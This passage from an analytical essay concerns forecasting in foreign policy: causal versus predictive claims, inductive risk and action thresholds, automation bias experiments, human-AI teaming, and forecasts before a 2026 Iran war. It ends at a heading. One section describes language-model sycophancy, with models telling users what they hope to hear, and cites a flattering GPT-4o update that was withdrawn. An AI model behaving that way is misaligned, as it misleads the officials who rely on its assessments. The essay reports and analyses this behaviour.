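The neighbour's government introduced subsidies only when it expected trouble, so a subsidy is a sign of trouble. If the tense months with subsidies were otherwise like those without, the subsidies lowered the chance of protest from 60% to 40%, and ending them would raise it again. Subsidies therefore help to forecast protest, but anyone who ended them because they correlate with protest would do harm.

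Acting on other predictors merely fails to prevent the event they predict. Use of Tor, a network that hides who is browsing, may rise before a protest, but blocking Tor does not remove the grievance behind the protest, and it leaves the government's forecasters with one less input.

The minister's 45% comes from the table, where protests followed in 18 of the 40 tense months. That average reflects the subsidies that the government paid in three-quarters of the 40 months. If the lender forced the government to stop paying them, the chance of protests would be 60%. *From algorithms to action* makes the same point about predictions for cancer patients, which assume that doctors will go on choosing treatments as they always have. Such a prediction cannot show what a new treatment policy would do. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the doctors who treated the test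 patients also followed the old policy.

A model can therefore be accurate and still do harm when people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues this for medicine, and something similar could happen in foreign policy. If a donor withdrew from every country whose forecast risk of collapse was above 50%, the withdrawals could cause more of them to collapse, which would make the model's record look excellent. Evaluators would have to compare the results of the donor's decisions with and without the model, a test that Lundberg and colleagues also recommend when accuracy is only a means to an end.

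### The option nobody took

Leaders usually choose between options, so they ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if someone takes a certain action. Suppose the minister's advisers tell her that the neighbour has a 70% chance of retaliating if she expels its ambassador and a 20% chance if she only sends a formal protest. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* describes causal inference as a special kind of prediction, about what value something would have under a supposition that may never come true. Both figures are predictions of this kind, and the 50-point gap between them is the effect the advisers expect from expelling the ambassador instead of only protesting.

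The decision-maker sends the formal protest and the neighbour does nothing, which is weak evidence for the 20% forecast for a protest. Nobody can score the 70% forecast for an expulsion, because nobody will find out what would have followed one. An adviser who opposed the expulsion could therefore have said 95% without risking her reputation.

Scoring the forecasts for every expulsion that governments carried out helps only partly, because a cautious government expels an ambassador only when it expects a mild response. The record may therefore contain few cases in which retaliation was likely. A forecaster who does well on it could still be badly wrong about the expulsions that ministers rejected as too dangerous.

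The minister needs to know how likely retaliation would be if she ordered an expulsion with relations as they are today. A model trained on past expulsions estimates how often retaliation follows them. Bad relations lead to both, so some of the 70% may reflect bad relations rather than the expulsion itself. A language model asked the question in plain words can make the same mistake by treating the imagined expulsion as evidence that relations have already worsened.

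Random choice would solve both problems. A donor that cannot supply every town at once could draw lots to decide which towns get food aid first, then compare how much unrest follows in each group. A ministry will not make a decision about an ambassador at random, so it has to argue from similar cases and assume that they were alike in everything else that mattered. Pentland and colleagues list how to rank the evidence for such causal claims as an unsolved problem. They expect that institutions will take about twenty years to start routinely using causal methods to analyse and govern social systems, but this estimate comes from a workshop of researchers in the area, who have an interest in a long programme of work.

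### How sure is sure enough?

Even when a decision calls only for a prediction, someone has to decide whether the probability is high enough to act on. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists face the same problem within science when they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to judge when it is strong enough, and Rudner held that this judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the claim that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

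Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, weighed by the harm each error would do. An analyst takes this risk when she writes that protests are "unlikely". If she is wrong, families may be in danger. If she raises the alarm without cause, the ministry pays for an evacuation and may offend the neighbouring country.

For a simple decision, the weighing takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose an evacuation costs 1, whatever happens, and fully averts a loss of 20 if there is violence. (The units are arbitrary.)

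| | Violence | No violence |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 20 | 0 |

If violence has probability p, staying has an expected cost of 20p, and evacuating always costs 1. Evacuation is the cheaper choice when 20p is greater than 1, which means when p is above 5%. In general, a fully effective precaution is worth taking when:

p > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it prevents

Now suppose a military intervention costs 10 and would avert a loss of 12. It is worthwhile only if p is above 10 ÷ 12, or about 83%. If both dangers have a 45% chance, the minister should evacuate the families but not intervene. Whether 45% is high enough to act on depends on what she is deciding. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 country-months, only 14% of the model's alarms were correct, but an alarm about the same danger would still justify this evacuation.

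The rule also shows when a better forecast is worth paying for. If more research raised the 45% forecast to 60%, neither decision would change, but if it lowered an 8% forecast to 3%, the families could stay. Accuracy matters most near the threshold. When a minor precaution guards against a great loss, the threshold is a small probability, and forecasts of small probabilities are hard to check because the events are rare.

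Few interventions are fully effective, and then the calculation needs a number that an ordinary forecast does not contain. If an action lowers the probability from p to q, it is worth taking when:

(p − q) × loss > cost

Suppose the danger has a 90% chance of occurring, above the 83% threshold, and the intervention would reduce that to 30%. The expected saving is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, which is less than the cost of 10, so the government should stay out. The forecast supplies the 90% but not the 30%, which is a causal claim about an intervention that has not happened. An intervention that provoked more violence would raise the probability above 90%.

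The costs and losses are value judgments, since someone has to decide how much worse a death is than a diplomatic quarrel. Only their ratio matters, so the minister does not need to put an absolute value on each. The rule assumes that the minister cares about average results over many decisions. A minister who fears a single catastrophe more than its effect on the average would justify can assign it a larger loss, which lowers the threshold for acting.

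She might instead distrust all the probabilities and choose whatever makes the worst case least bad, a rule known as minimax. She would then evacuate, because 1 is less than 20. She would also intervene, even if the danger had a 1% chance, because 10 is less than 12. A leader who acts whenever advisers cannot "rule out" an attack is reasoning in much the same way. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called minimax an unprofitable extreme of caution as a general rule, but thought it might suit some decisions.

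### Can forecasters leave the values to the minister?

Jeffrey's article was mainly a reply to Rudner. He argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, only assign probabilities to them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them, but if the scientist reports the probability, each can apply their own threshold.

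This is a good argument for putting the 45% in the minister's briefing instead of "protests are possible". An aid agency and an army can use the same figure for different decisions. Jeffrey admitted that his view had great difficulties, including the need for a satisfactory theory of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 45% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 45%. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but conceded that Rudner's point was a serious difficulty for his view.

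Douglas's more practical answer, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, is that scientists make risky choices long before they calculate a probability. In a 1978 study, researchers at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and put samples of their livers on slides. Pathologists later examined the same slides twice more, and the three evaluations produced different tumour counts. The seven experts in the last evaluation disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that evaluation. Counting every doubtful growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while counting none of them may leave the public exposed.

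People who turn news into event data have to make similar choices, such as whether 200 people shouting outside a ministry count as a protest and whether a report from a partisan newspaper is reliable enough to include. If they count every doubtful case, the model is trained on data that contain more protests and tends to forecast more of them. The minister can decide whether 45% is high enough to act on, but she cannot correct for choices in the data that she doesn't know about.

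Hiding sensitive information from the people who classify the data can reduce deliberate or unconscious bias. This did not fully work for the rats, because the pathologists could tell from liver damage which animals had received the higher doses. Hiding such information would be at least as hard with news reports, since coders can usually tell whether the government facing a protest is an ally.

A record of scored forecasts is only a partial answer to Douglas. Whether a 45% forecast is well calibrated depends on which events someone decided to count as protests. If that definition includes 200 people shouting, a minister who pictures burning cars may misread even a well-calibrated forecast.

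Advisers also have to put results into words, and often into a recommendation. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion on practical grounds for people who advise governments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright, in *Inductive risk, science, and values*, argue that no formal method can settle every trade-off in an inquiry, so it is better to make the choices openly. An adviser still cannot treat her wishes as evidence. The harm an invasion would do can affect how much proof she demands before dismissing the possibility, but it is not evidence of whether an invasion is under way.

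### Roff's argument, premise by premise

Roff's warning about forecasts of social behaviour draws on the idea of inductive risk. Her main premises are that the AI systems contain little theory, that they rely on weak proxies for what people think and feel, and that nobody has a secure ground truth to test them against. She concludes that it is increasingly risky to base recommendations to senior leaders on such forecasts unless the policy community understands how the systems work.

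Roff's argument about theory starts from the gap between a limited set of observations and any general conclusion. On the view she describes, good science narrows this gap with good theories, while predictive systems "live in the gap". She finds these systems typically "atheoretical", or built from theories that developers have cut down to fit the available proxies. She thinks they therefore have no sound way to weigh different kinds of evidence against one another. But fitting a model does weight each input by how well it helps to predict past cases, and outsiders can test the result on new ones. A government that only needs to prepare for an event can use a forecast without a theory of what causes it. Theory does not guarantee good forecasts either, since some of the most prominent theories of conflict have predicted badly.

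Her premise is much stronger when a government wants to intervene, because a correlation without a causal theory can mislead it badly, as the subsidy example shows. Even then, developers don't always have to choose between accuracy and theory. Hofman and colleagues suggest building the most accurate model first, then looking for a simpler version that predicts almost as well and gives some insight into causes.

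One objection to Roff's criticism of proxies is that only the end product matters. She allows that this "may be true" before she turns to errors in how software reads text, but the objection deserves more weight. A word list that fails to measure anger can still improve a forecast if certain words become more common before protests. Shmueli traces the difference between explaining and predicting to this gap between abstractions and the data that represent them. So the flaws Roff found in EMBERS's emotion scores weaken the claim that a crowd is angry more than they weaken the forecast that it will march. They still matter if an adviser tells a minister that anger is the explanation, because the minister may then try to calm people who are not angry or are angry about something else.

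She also objects that developers choose the algorithm and its settings, so the results are partly subjective. Hofman and his co-authors provide good evidence for this. They analysed one set of tweets with one simple model and varied only defensible choices, such as how to measure success and which tweets to leave out. Depending on those choices, a researcher could have concluded that the predictions were extremely accurate or that 60% of the variation remained unexplained. The objection is weaker when someone other than the developer chooses the questions and the score in advance, as in the ViEWS and Metaculus contests.

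The premise about ground truth combines two problems, establishing whether a predicted event happened and establishing why people act. Roff accepts that the events EMBERS predicted either happened or did not, so its accuracy could be tested. Her doubts about this kind of record concern who keeps it and how well. But she also writes that "we do not have access a priori to a ground truth about human actions". She is referring here to why people act, and she argues that no ethical experiment could establish that everyone in a given situation will behave in a given way. The evidence needed to check a claim therefore depends on whether the claim is about what happened or about why people acted.

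| Claim | What could check it |
|---|---|
| Teachers marched in the capital on Friday | News reports, photographs and observers' counts |
| They marched because of the wage freeze | Interviews and leaflets, though people may hide or misjudge their motives |
| They would have stayed at home if the government had raised wages | Only comparison with similar cases |

A forecast of the march needs only the evidence in the top row, and a 45% forecast already allows for people in the same situation behaving differently. But having no record of motives becomes a serious problem when officials choose a response. An offer of more pay may keep the teachers at home if they are marching over wages, but it probably won't if they are marching because the police arrested a colleague.

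The weakest step in the argument is from these premises to the conclusion that the recommendations are unsafe, because what counts as safe depends on the decision. Roff lists providing aid, withdrawing support and sending troops together, but under the threshold rule each has its own threshold, and sending troops also requires good evidence that they would help.

Roff's premises also apply to human advisers. An analyst working without a model has incomplete theories, reads word choice and body language as signs of intent, and can rarely confirm a foreign leader's motives. Roff concedes that human prediction may be no better than AI in some cases, so a fair test would compare the two on the same questions. Since she wrote, the best language-model systems have matched professional forecasters in some tests on public questions, without an agreed theory of why people act. This counts against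 inferring that forecasts will be poor because theories are incomplete.

A minister can know that a march is likely without knowing how to prevent it. At the start of her paper, Roff describes the belief that "if we know what will occur, we can intervene in that causal chain". Her premises are a better argument against that belief than against forecasting. She also claims that senior leaders may rely too heavily on such forecasts, but this is a claim about how people behave, and analysing the models alone cannot settle it.

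## Why leaders rely on forecasts too much or too little

Suppose a forecasting system gives mass protests in the neighbouring capital a 20% chance, while the foreign minister's own guess is 60%. Roff fears that leaders in her position will adjust their guesses too far towards the system's figure. Experiments show that people sometimes do, but also that national-security professionals can adjust too little.

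### How much trust is too much?

Over-reliance is trust beyond what a system's record justifies, so it depends on how accurate both the system and its user are. Let H be the minister's average avoidable error, the (p − q)² part of her expected Brier score, and let M be the machine's. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the minister should move this share of the way from her own figure to the machine's:

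weight on the machine = H ÷ (H + M)

If the minister and the machine are equally good, the machine's forecast gets a weight of 50% and she should end up at 40%. If H is 0.04 and M is 0.01, the weight is 80% and she should end up at 28%. In that second case, stopping at 40% would be under-reliance, but adopting the machine's 20% would be over-reliance, because her own guess still adds some information even though the machine is a much better forecaster. Nobody can measure H and M separately, but if the minister and the machine answer the same questions, the difference between their average Brier scores estimates H − M.

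Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call acting on wrong output an error of commission. Someone might, for example, evacuate an embassy after a false alarm even though the ambassador reports that the city is calm. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst ignores a report that a union has hired 200 buses. Complacency means no longer checking a system because it usually works, and it often leads to errors of omission.

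Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. This is sensible if algorithms are better at the task. Algorithm aversion means choosing human judgment over an algorithm despite evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles helped to cause two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that the established practice of using the automated settings by default made these accidents more likely. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and her co-authors report that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme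 stress, rejected the identification.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on AI with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

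The chance that people changed their answer after advice from the AI varied with their background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds in government, an adviser who has used a chatbot for a few months may be more easily misled than one who has never used one.

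But changing an answer is automation bias only when the advice is wrong. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from people who did badly in the practice rounds. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the changes that affected accuracy improved it, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The 16% is an estimate from a curve fitted to everyone, so it is less certain than the rise from 20% to 25%.

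The participants followed the human adviser more often than the AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, but followed the AI more often when testing was unfinished. The description of the AI's testing also had less effect on people who distrusted AI in general. An agency that publishes its system's record may therefore persuade mainly officials who were already inclined to trust it.

In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the other group, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences. The cadets changed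 their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the comparison group, and AI tools became much more common in between. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%, little better than guessing.

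The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. The analysis is meant to cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the 1,592 rounds it counts are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people had five easier rounds each, and 45% of those rounds, or about 1,580, came with advice). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person, so someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected good advice. The experiment shows little about whether cadets refuse good advice, though it is useful evidence that they resist bad advice.

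### Experts who ignore advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards the advice they receive:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the minister lowers her estimate from 60% to 50% after seeing the machine's forecast of 20%, she has moved 10 of the 40 points towards it, so her weight on advice is 25%. In earlier research, people moved 30–35% of the way on average, although they would usually have been more accurate if they had moved halfway.

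In one of Logg's experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", one pound below his actual weight. They moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Results were similar for forecasts of how songs would do in the charts and of whom a stranger would find attractive. When the team asked other researchers to predict the outcome of one of these experiments, those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

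Those researchers had reason to expect aversion, because a well-known 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found it. Logg and colleagues explain that participants in that study who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even though it was still more accurate than the human alternative. They were more forgiving of mistakes by people. Participants who had not seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or were indifferent. The two papers are compatible, because people may trust an algorithm at first and then abandon it after seeing it fail.

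Even excellent forecasts of rare events often look wrong. A leader who counts every false alarm as a failure will soon drop a system like the invented conflict model, whose alarms were worth investigating even though most were false.

Leaders can also come to rely too much on a system they have never seen fail. A system that never predicts a coup may be right for ten years, and a leader may come to trust it to warn of one. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

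Logg and her co-authors compared 70 American national-security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public. Everyone guessed a man's weight and made three forecasts. The public relied more on algorithmic advice than on human advice, while the professionals relied little on either. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

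The evidence that the professionals were reluctant to use the advice is stronger than the evidence that this made them less accurate. The advice was the average forecast from a forecasting tournament. It gave a 20% chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and Tesla narrowly missed that number. It gave only a 12% chance of Western sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, but sanctions came on 29 December. It gave a 54% chance that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017, which it did in March. These three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. With three other questions, ignoring the advice might have reduced the professionals' accuracy much more, or even improved it.

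Since the professionals discounted human advice as well, their behaviour looks more like confidence in their own judgment than distrust of machines. Similarly, in another of Logg's experiments, where participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another person's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

Officials have less reason for such confidence than they think. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners. They estimated the probability that statements such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined" were true. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one version of the survey.

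Overconfidence this large can make a good forecast look absurd. Suppose the minister is 90% sure that protests will break out, and the system puts the chance at 40%. She may conclude from the 50-point gap that the system is broken. But if she is as overconfident as the officials, who were right 57% of the time when they were 90% sure, her estimate should be 57%, which is only 17 points above the system's.

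The Canadian intelligence reports that Mandel and Barnes studied had the opposite fault, underconfidence. The survey measured quick intuitions, while several people may check and soften an intelligence report before it goes out. Leaders can rely on intuition even when they have time to deliberate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* gives the example of the George W. Bush administration, which made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

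### How caveats disappear on the way up

A leader can also misjudge a forecast because of what happens to it before it reaches her. Roff quotes Schrodt's remark about throwing models "over the wall" and then a second admission, "We don't know what happens to them". If modellers never find out how officials read their forecasts, they can't correct a misreading.

A forecast can be distorted on its way to a leader without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the analyst again turns a 20% forecast into "protests remain unlikely, but the risk has risen sharply", and leaves out a warning in the model's documentation that it often misses protests organised by word of mouth. An editor who needs to save a line cuts "remain unlikely", because the rise is the news. The policy adviser turns this into "a serious risk of unrest during the visit". The minister now believes that a protest is more likely than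 not. If the editor had cut the second half of the sentence instead, the minister would have believed there was nothing to worry about. Either way, she doesn't learn about the protests the model tends to miss.

Putting a probability into words loses information, even when nobody edits the wording afterwards. American intelligence standards require analysts to use set expressions of uncertainty, in which "unlikely" covers chances from 20% to 45%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance of an event is above 30%, a minister told that the event is "unlikely" cannot tell whether to take it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people better understood lists of terms based on evidence about how readers interpret them than the lists used by the US National Intelligence Council and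 Britain's Defence Intelligence.

Pictures can leave out even more information. Schrodt writes in slides for Parus Analytics that decision-makers now expect visual displays and "won't read things any more". If a map uses red for every country with a conflict alarm, one with a 14% chance of conflict looks the same as one with a 60% chance.

Many officials have resisted giving leaders numerical probabilities because they fear that precise figures will encourage rash decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national-security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This favours putting a figure such as 20% in a minister's briefing, although a survey cannot show what the minister would do in a real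 crisis.

Friedman and colleagues found that the professionals became more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities as numbers, especially those who were least accurate. In the larger 2025 survey, some officials answered in words and others in percentages, with no meaningful difference in their biases, so the effect may be small or may depend on the task.

Leaders can misread a probability even when it is reported to them accurately. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the suspected compound at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and by other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. The difference between 40% and 60% mattered only if he would have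 ordered the raid at 60% but not at 40%. Calling the chance a coin flip also makes it sound as if the analysts knew little. They must have had a great deal of evidence to reach 50%, because the chance for almost any other house in the world was close to zero.

A leader who treats every forecast below 50% as a "no" will ignore nearly all warnings of rare events. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, whose Early Warning Project ranks countries by their risk of mass killing, has had to address whether forecasts below 50% are still useful. The museum uses the ranking to choose which countries to examine more closely, then asks a pool of human forecasters about particular cases.

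### Fluent explanations and agreeable machines

Unlike a risk model, a language model can support its number with several persuasive paragraphs. These can help an analyst catch a mistake, such as a citation of an article from the wrong year, but they can also make her trust a bad forecast. Kahn and her co-authors point out that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false statements, which are harder to notice than an obvious breakdown. They cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or take too much effort to understand, especially among people who know little about AI. The review found that measures against misplaced trust work best when they make people engage critically with the output and check it independently.

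The explanation may not even describe how the system reached its forecast. In the invented example where a scaffold ran a model five times, the median forecast was 18% and a statistical correction lowered it to 12%. If the system displays the reasoning from the middle run, the minister reads an argument for 18% next to a forecast of 12%. The argument may be convincing and the forecast may be good, but the argument doesn't explain why the forecast is 12%.

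Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the answers they want. It can arise in training because developers adjust models partly using people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model's answers too flattering and agreeable.

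The aircraft experiments could not detect this problem, because their advice did not depend on the participant's first answer. A minister's aide who asks a language model "Why are protests unlikely next month?" has revealed the answer he hopes for. If the model gives four good reasons, he may report that the AI agrees with the minister, although it might have given four equally good reasons for the opposite view. The minister then relies too much on her own guess, which now seems to have independent support. The aide could check by asking in a new conversation why protests are likely, then comparing the probabilities the model gives each time. Human advisers also flatter leaders, but over the years a minister can learn which ones do.

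Long use of AI may also make people worse at judging its output. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement by an American association of specialists in how people work with machines, quotes a National Academies study that cites decades of research. The study found that automation and AI leave people with a poor understanding of what the systems are doing, decisions biased by the systems' output, and weaker skills. HFES was urging Congress to restrict military AI, so it selected evidence of harm. But if analysts lose skill because they stop making their own forecasts, their error H grows, and so does the weight they should give the machine. Heavy reliance on the machine could then become justified because that reliance had made the analysts worse.

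### Do people and machines forecast better together?

Simply showing people a machine's forecast has mixed results. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, describes a competition sponsored by American intelligence in which statistical forecasts improved the accuracy of only some of the human forecasters. Averaging worked better in two studies where experts adjusted a model's predictions. The average of the expert's figure and the model's was more accurate than either, and equal weights were best on average.

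Weighting the two forecasts equally may be a poor choice when the machine is much more accurate than the person. If the person's expected error (H) is 0.04 and the machine's (M) is 0.01, a simple average has an expected error of 0.0125, which is worse than using the machine alone. Giving the machine's forecast 80% of the weight lowers the expected error to 0.008.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. One reason is that people accept some of the AI's wrong answers and reject some of its right ones. The paper's method avoids this by having a person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides.

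The table shows how this works when each person is right 70% of the time and all errors are independent. (The figures are invented.)

| AI alone | Person and AI, with a second person if they disagree | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|
| 60% right | 74.2% right | 78.4% right |
| 80% right | 82.6% right | 78.4% right |
| 90% right | 86.8% right | 78.4% right |

People and the AI together are more accurate than either alone only in the middle row, where the AI is somewhat better than the people. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the people overrule it too often, so a government that cared only about accuracy would use the AI alone.

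Berger and colleagues then applied the method to six existing datasets, two on geopolitical forecasting and the others on skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. The method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28–44% fewer human decisions. The comparison was with people voting, so it doesn't show that adding people improved on the AI alone.

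The gains also shrink when people and AI make the same mistakes. That is less likely if the person has information the model lacks, as an embassy officer may. She should write down her own forecast before she sees the model's, because the model's forecast may otherwise influence hers.

### From cadets to heads of government

None of these experiments tested a minister or head of government deciding whether to act on a real forecast. Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by noting that relatively junior personnel, not "elites working in the White House", identify aircraft. The cadets were about 22 years old, and Kahn and her colleagues list mid-career and late-career officers among the groups that still need testing. The 2025 survey came closest to senior leaders, since many of its participants held the rank from which armies choose generals, but it measured overconfidence,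 not reliance on machines.

Some of the findings probably carry over to leaders. Overconfidence was about as large among officials as among the public, and it appeared in all 19 groups of officials studied. Promotion to minister is unlikely to remove it. Leaders may be more prone to it, because they have reached the top by trusting their own judgment, and subordinates may hesitate to contradict them.

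The findings on automation bias are harder to apply to leaders. Participants had seconds to identify an aircraft and could see the machine's answer. A minister may have days to decide, can ask other advisers, and knows she will be blamed if things go wrong. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. Leaders also have political reasons, absent from the aircraft tests, to accept or reject a forecast, such as whether it supports a policy they have already announced.

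fp21 reports that policymakers often ignore predictions, which fits the professionals in Logg's experiment better than it fits Roff's fear. But carrying on as before isn't always under-reliance, because a new forecast may leave the risk on the same side of the threshold for acting. An outsider who sees no change in policy can't tell whether she dismissed the forecast or weighed it correctly.

Over-reliance may be more likely among analysts than among the leaders they advise, as when a hurried analyst edits a judgment that software has drafted. If the advice doesn't mention the model, the minister receives its forecast as the analyst's own opinion. Even a leader who distrusts algorithms can rely on one too much if she doesn't know it shaped the advice.

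## What was forecast before and during the 2026 Iran war

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, their leaders heard a forecast that an attack would set off a revolt against the Iranian government, the kind of forecast Roff wrote about. No revolt came in the first weeks, and commentators in several countries have since blamed AI for the forecast. The published evidence suggests that humans made it, but that evidence is incomplete and much of it comes from people with a stake in the story.

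Claims about the war can be sorted into three grades. A claim is documented if someone in a position to know has made it publicly. It is reported from unnamed sources if journalists learned it from officials they do not name. It is asserted by a party if a warring government makes it about the other side without giving evidence.

### An uprising within days

Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues described the forecast in the New York Times in March 2026, three weeks into the war, after interviewing more than a dozen current and former officials, most of whom spoke anonymously. David Barnea, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service Mossad, told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that his service could probably rouse the Iranian opposition within days of the war's start, and that riots and other acts of rebellion might then bring down the government. Barnea also presented the plan to senior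 American officials in Washington in mid-January. Netanyahu adopted it and used Mossad's optimism to help convince President Trump that collapse was a realistic goal.

Many officials disagreed, including analysts in Israeli military intelligence. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported more of the American warnings, citing people familiar with the pre-war meetings. *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war* (Güngör, 2026) and NDTV's *Tulsi Gabbard 'Predicted' Iran War Course Even Before Trump Greenlit It* relay the Journal's report. The reports of all the forecasts in the table therefore rely on unnamed sources.

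| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American military leaders | Iranians would not come out to protest while bombs were falling | No uprising in the first three weeks |
| American intelligence agencies | A mass uprising was unlikely, and hard-liners would most likely keep control | Hard-liners kept control |
| Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence | Killing the supreme leader would probably bring in a more hard-line successor | Ali Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the Revolutionary Guard came to dominate politics |
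| Gabbard | Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American forces and partners | Iran did both |

Iran's government, which the uprising was meant to topple, has survived the bombing. Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire in April, according to Hindustan Times' *Mojtaba Khamenei signals new Strait of Hormuz phase amid shaky ceasefire*. An interim truce followed in June, but the 60 days set aside for nuclear talks ran out on 17 August without a settlement. On 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Iran's top security official was still refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz until the other side met seven conditions. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had redirected at least 163 ships. Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a new government.

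As reported, Barnea's forecast had no probability and no definition of an uprising, but it had a rough deadline, which passed without one. Other versions had no deadline, which made them harder to refute. In his first address of the war, Trump told Iranians to take over their government "when we are finished", and three weeks later Netanyahu said it was too early to tell whether they would.

It was also a forecast about the effect of an intervention. Iranians had held mass protests in January, which the government put down fairly quickly, killing thousands. Those protests were good evidence of anger, but not of what bombing and secret operations would add to it. Nate Swanson, who had been on Trump's Iran negotiating team, told the New York Times on the record that many Iranians disliked the regime but "don't want to die opposing it". Barnea was also assessing a plan that his own service would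 carry out, which gave him a reason to be optimistic.

Accounts of officials' doubts should also be discounted somewhat. Because the war went badly, officials who warned against it have more reason to tell journalists what they predicted than those who expected it to go well. Mazzetti and colleagues reported the doubts about an uprising five months before the Journal's account, which makes their report the better evidence, but the hoped-for revolt had already failed to appear when they published it.

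### Maven and the targets

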